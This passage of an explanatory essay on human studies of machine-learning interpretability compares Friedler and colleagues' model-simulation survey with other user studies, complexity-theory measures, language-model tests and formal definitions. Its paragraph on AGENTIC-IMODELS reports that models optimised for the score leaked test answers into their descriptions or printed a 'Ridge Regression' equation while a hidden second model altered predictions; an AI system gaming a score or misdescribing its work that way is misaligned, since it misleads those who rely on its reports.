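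This also makes it hard to use the limit of about 100 operations, suggested in the revised version of the paper, as more than a rough description of the models in this survey. In a tree, 100 operations correspond to a path of about 33 questions, each a single comparison. In a logistic regression, the same number includes many multiplications, so a single limit would treat very different amounts of human work as equal. And because the operation counts for logistic regression and networks don't overlap, the limit may partly separate kinds of model rather than easy cases from hard ones.

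Friedler and colleagues' confidence in the count also changed between versions. In the first, they wrote that it opened the possibility of assessing other kinds of model "without running a user study". In the revised version, they called for further work instead. In the later workshop paper, they returned to the original claim, a few lines after acknowledging that accuracy showed no clear trend for two of the three kinds of model. The revised version fits the evidence better. To replace a user study, the count would have to predict how accurately people handle a kind of model that nobody has tested yet, and in this study it did not clearly predict accuracy even within logistic regression or neural networks.

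### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Friedler and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the study: it used artificial data, its two definitions cover only part of what people mean by interpretability, and the survey may not fully capture even those definitions.

Friedler and her colleagues also stress that the results apply to the models in the formats people saw. This matters most for the comparison between logistic regression and networks. They suggest that simulation scores were close because the worksheets looked similar. Yet the two-input network's worksheet had nearly ten times as many blanks as the logistic regression's. If slips in individual blanks were the main difficulty, the network's score should have been much lower, but the gap was only four percentage points. Something common to both worksheets, such as the final formula or the tedium of the arithmetic, may have lowered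 both scores. Showing people the same model in several formats would reveal how much of the trees' lead comes from the flow chart.

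## How other tests of interpretability compare

Friedler and colleagues treated running a model by hand as part of understanding it. Three other studies also asked people to predict a model's output, and their additional tasks help show how useful that ability is. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people followed a model's good predictions and noticed its bad ones. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how different kinds of complexity in a set of rules affect the people reading it. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models usually called interpretable with black boxes, whose workings people can't readily follow. All three studies predate ChatGPT, and none concerns a language model.

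| Study | Size | What people saw | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 people in four experiments | A linear model of apartment prices, with its weights visible or hidden | Predicted the model's output, then estimated the real price |
| Lage and colleagues | 900 people recruited, 367 analysed | If-then rules about fictional aliens | Predicted an output, checked a suggested one, or said whether a changed input would alter the result |
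| Bell and colleagues | 160 observations in each of four groups | Two interpretable and two black-box kinds of model | Predicted the output and named the most important input |

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In the apartment experiments, all participants saw the same apartments and predicted prices. The model used either two or eight inputs, and some participants saw its weights, while others saw only its output. In the two-input version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot $1,000.

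People predicted the model's output best when it had two inputs and visible weights. They did worst when it had eight inputs and visible weights, even worse than when the weights were hidden. This fits Lipton's point that a supposedly transparent kind of model can still be too large for a person to work through.

Being able to predict the model did not make people trust it more in practice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far each person's own price estimate was from the model's and found no significant difference between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the visible two-input model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the second experiment did not reproduce this difference.

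The third experiment measured "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction after seeing it, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. This measure showed no significant difference either. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

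The most troubling result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, which made its price far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this price than people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two causes for the gap. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout, and people who had just predicted the model's output correctly may have anchored on that number when making their own estimate. The gap disappeared in the third experiment, in which people priced every apartment before seeing the model. In the fourth, the researchers removed the prediction task and people who saw the weights still did worse, so anchoring on their own prediction can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers added a warning about the unusual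 combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the gap was no longer significant.

A test of simulation alone would have ranked the visible two-input model first and missed this problem. But visible weights can help people find faults. The researchers used the large bathroom weight to work out which apartments would mislead the model. The experiments tested laypeople pricing one apartment after another, a different task from auditing a model.

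### Time, errors and different kinds of complexity

Lage and colleagues wrote their rules by hand so they could change one feature at a time. The rules described which foods an alien liked or which medicines it needed, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same terms recurred, and how many new concepts the reader had to learn. A concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules and sometimes has a name.

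Each additional line added about one second to the time people took, while each additional concept added about six. Repeating terms had no significant effect. People were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules included its full meaning each time, by about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine. This is surprising, since breaking a long rule into named parts seems likely to simplify it. The result may be relevant to neural networks, where a reader has to work out each node's value before using it in the next layer.

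None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder questions probably slowed them down rather than causing more mistakes. The researchers had also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions and a few people who took more than five minutes on one question. These exclusions removed the people most likely to make mistakes and left only 41% of recruits, compared with 93% in Friedler and colleagues' study.

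Friedler and colleagues found a similar pattern for logistic regression and neural networks: as the number of operations increased, people took longer but were not clearly less accurate. Time seems to be the more sensitive measure when people can work as long as they like. But if one concept takes as much time as six lines, a count that treats every element alike will predict even time poorly.

In all six of Lage and colleagues' experiments, the odds of a correct answer were between 31% and 82% lower for questions about a changed input than for simulation. A plausible reason is that people had to work through the rules twice, once for each input. Guessing can't explain the difference, because the questions about changes had only two possible answers and should have been easier to guess. In the 2019 study, people had already worked out the original result before they got the "what if" question,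 and with trees they did equally well on both tasks. The difficulty of a "what if" question therefore depends partly on how much of the work people have already done when they reach it.

### When black boxes do as well

Bell and colleagues used two realistic policy problems: identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house prices in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors would know which homes to inspect. People found the interpretable models no easier to understand than the black boxes. The differences were not statistically significant, and people working with black boxes had the best average scores on both tasks in both settings.

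A familiar diagram can mislead people. When asked to name the most important input to a decision tree, they often chose the one in the top question, even when another mattered more. Extra information could also confuse them. Some participants saw explanations from SHAP, a tool that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, but these helped only in some cases.

The two studies measured different abilities, so this result does not necessarily contradict the large lead that trees had in 2019. Someone who reads about a student with poor grades can guess that a model will predict failure without knowing anything about the model. Friedler and colleagues prevented such guesses by labelling their inputs with letters, because they were testing whether people can follow a procedure. Bell and colleagues tested whether people can anticipate a result by any means, which is closer to how a school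 administrator would use a model.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the models were equally easy. If each observation was a right or wrong answer, a comparison of two groups of 160 could have missed a gap of up to about 11 percentage points. It could have missed a gap as small as the four points between logistic regression and networks in the 2019 simulation task, but probably not one as large as the 17 points between trees and networks.

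### How hard the questions are for a computer

Other researchers have looked for measures of interpretability that don't require human participants. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proposed one in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, based on how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model. They call one kind of model more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question about the first kind belongs to an easier class of problem.

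They considered models whose inputs are all yes or no. In the table, "easy" means that a computer method can always find the answer in time that grows manageably with the size of the model. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no such method exists. The linear models make the same yes-or-no predictions as logistic regression.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
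|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that must change to alter the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The first question shows where the differences come from. Suppose a linear model approves applicants whose total is zero or more, and one applicant has a total of −4. Changing three of the applicant's answers would add 3, 2 and 2. Taking the largest first raises the total to −1 and then to 1, so the fewest changes that would reverse the decision is two. This shortcut fails in a neural network, where the effect of one change can depend on all the others. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, and in the worst case every known method needs a search that becomes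 impractically large as inputs are added.

All three questions are easier to answer for trees than for networks. The first two are also easier for linear models than for networks. The third is equally hard for both, although a computer can quickly approximate the count for a linear model but not for a network. Barceló and colleagues also proved, under a further assumption, that the first question is harder for much deeper networks, for example with 36 layers rather than 6. These results support the folk hypotheses. They don't show that either trees or linear models are easier overall, whereas people in the 2019 study did clearly better with trees.

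But Friedler and colleagues asked different questions. Computing a model's output for a given input is easy, in this sense, for all three kinds of model, and so is recomputing it after a given change to the input. The theory therefore wouldn't distinguish between the models on either of the 2019 tasks. It also leaves out the effort of doing arithmetic by hand and covers only the worst case, which may never arise in a model with two inputs. Barceló and colleagues present their work as comparing a formal notion of interpretability with common belief, and do not claim to have found the right definition.

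Their second question also reveals a weakness of trees. Suppose a tree first splits on whether an applicant rents, then refuses anyone with an income below 50 on either branch. A renter with an income of 30 would read the path as "refused because you rent and your income is below 50", although income alone guarantees the refusal. A person could therefore score perfectly on both of the 2019 tasks and still give a misleading reason for the result. *No silver bullet*, an article on explaining interpretable models, argues that explanations read off such models by hand can contain any number of these redundant conditions. A computer can quickly remove conditions until every one that remains is necessary, but the result may not be the shortest possible explanation, which Barceló and colleagues proved is hard to find.

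### Language models as test subjects

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, put similar questions to a language model instead of people. In each of 200 tests, they fitted a statistical model to artificial data, printed it as text and gave the text to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, with a question about how the fitted model behaves. For example, they might give GPT-4o the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01 and ask for the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are zero. The answer is 5.97. In other tests, GPT-4o had to say which input matters most, how the output would change if an input changed, or what input value would produce a given output.

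The researchers used 43 tests while developing new models and kept 157 for the final scores. Of those 157, GPT-4o answered 69% correctly for ordinary linear regression, 66% for a small tree with up to eight end points and predictions smoothed in a further step, and 71% for a tree with only four end points. It answered 17% correctly for TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables, although TabPFN predicted more accurately than any other standard model in the comparison. The paper plots scores for plain trees and an ordinary neural network but doesn't give the figures.

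Across all the models tested during development, GPT-4o did almost equally well on a basic prediction (90%) and on a prediction for a different input (89%). A simple "what if" question only requires another simulation, both for a language model and for people using tree diagrams. GPT-4o did much worse when it had to find an input that would produce a given output (25%).

These scores are useful for their intended purpose of designing tools that AI agents can read. When the researchers gave the new models to four data-analysis agents, the agents' performance on a set of analysis problems improved by 8% to 73%. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear what the scores show about human readers, and there are reasons to doubt that they show much.

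In the tests with language models, linear regression scored slightly above the small tree, while people in the 2019 study did far better with trees than with logistic regression. The comparison is loose because the tasks and formats differed, but boredom with multiplication affects people and not language models. The scores also depend on which language model is used. When the researchers repeated the development tests with the newer GPT-5.4, TabPFN's score fell to about zero. GPT-5.4 tended to decline when the text did not contain the answer, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was right by chance. Guessing inflates these scores, much as it does in studies with human participants.

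Optimising for the score creates a further problem. Some of the new models' descriptions included the answers to the development tests. Others were simple but left out part of the model. HingeEBM, for example, prints a short equation labelled "Ridge Regression", a standard linear method, but a hidden second model can adjust the predictions. It scored 71%, above real linear regression, though someone who worked through the printed equation would get only an approximation of the model's output. In the 2019 study, the chart or worksheet contained the whole model, so a correct calculation always gave the model's answer.

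### Interpretability as a formal property

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, take a different view of when user studies are necessary. They argue that after deciding which conditions make a model interpretable to a particular user, one can check mathematically whether a model meets them, without a user study. They reserve user studies for the choices that depend on people, such as which conditions to adopt and how to display the model.

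Their own theory requires a model to use concepts in the same sense as the user, to produce output that depends only on those concepts, and to combine them in ways the user can work through. By default, neither logistic regression nor decision trees meet any of these three conditions, because both rely on their inputs already being concepts the user understands. Income and debt may be such concepts, but pixels are not, and neither are the inputs called a and b in the 2019 study. A model can therefore pass a test of simulation and still fail this definition.

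Barbiero and colleagues' theory leaves some questions to experiments. They say that nobody could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, which is surely right, but a formal check needs a specific limit, and only evidence from people can show whether it should be 10 conditions or 100. They also accept that user studies could refute the claim that a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Friedler and colleagues tested whether people can do this.

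Their first condition is also hard to check without people. When they trained language models to use 623 concepts, they extracted the concepts automatically and measured the models' agreement with those labels, so the test did not show that any human user shares the meanings. This matters because, in another of their experiments, two pre-trained models that compared images by how red they were sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped places.

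Formal checks and human tests can still work together, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim advised for proxies. Once experiments have shown what a group of users can handle, a formal check can apply that limit to thousands of models.

### Friedler's later work on explanations

After 2019, Friedler turned to explanations that don't require anyone to run the model. In 2020, she, Scheidegger and two colleagues published *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* at the machine learning conference ICML. In 2021, they published a paper on measuring the limits of these explanations. Shapley values, which come from game theory and are the basis of SHAP, measure each input's average effect on the output across every order in which the inputs could be added.

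For a linear model with independent inputs, this is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The lender's applicant had an income of 30 and debts of 20. If the average applicant has an income of 40 and debts of 10, income contributes 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1 to the logistic regression total and debt contributes −0.2 × (20 − 10) = −2. Debt therefore counts twice as much as income in the refusal.

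From July 2021 to December 2022, Friedler was assistant director for data and democracy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In October 2022 the office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, and Friedler co-wrote the article that introduced it. Under its principle on notice and explanation, people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them, even if they never see the model.

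*Feature Responsiveness Scores*, which Friedler published with three colleagues in 2025, is about explanations for recourse, meaning a person's ability to obtain a different decision. The lender's applicant would be approved after raising income by 5 or cutting debts by 2.5. The importance scores of −1 and −2 don't give these figures. They would change if the average applicant were different, even though this applicant would still need the same improvement. They also don't show whether the applicant is able to change income or debts.
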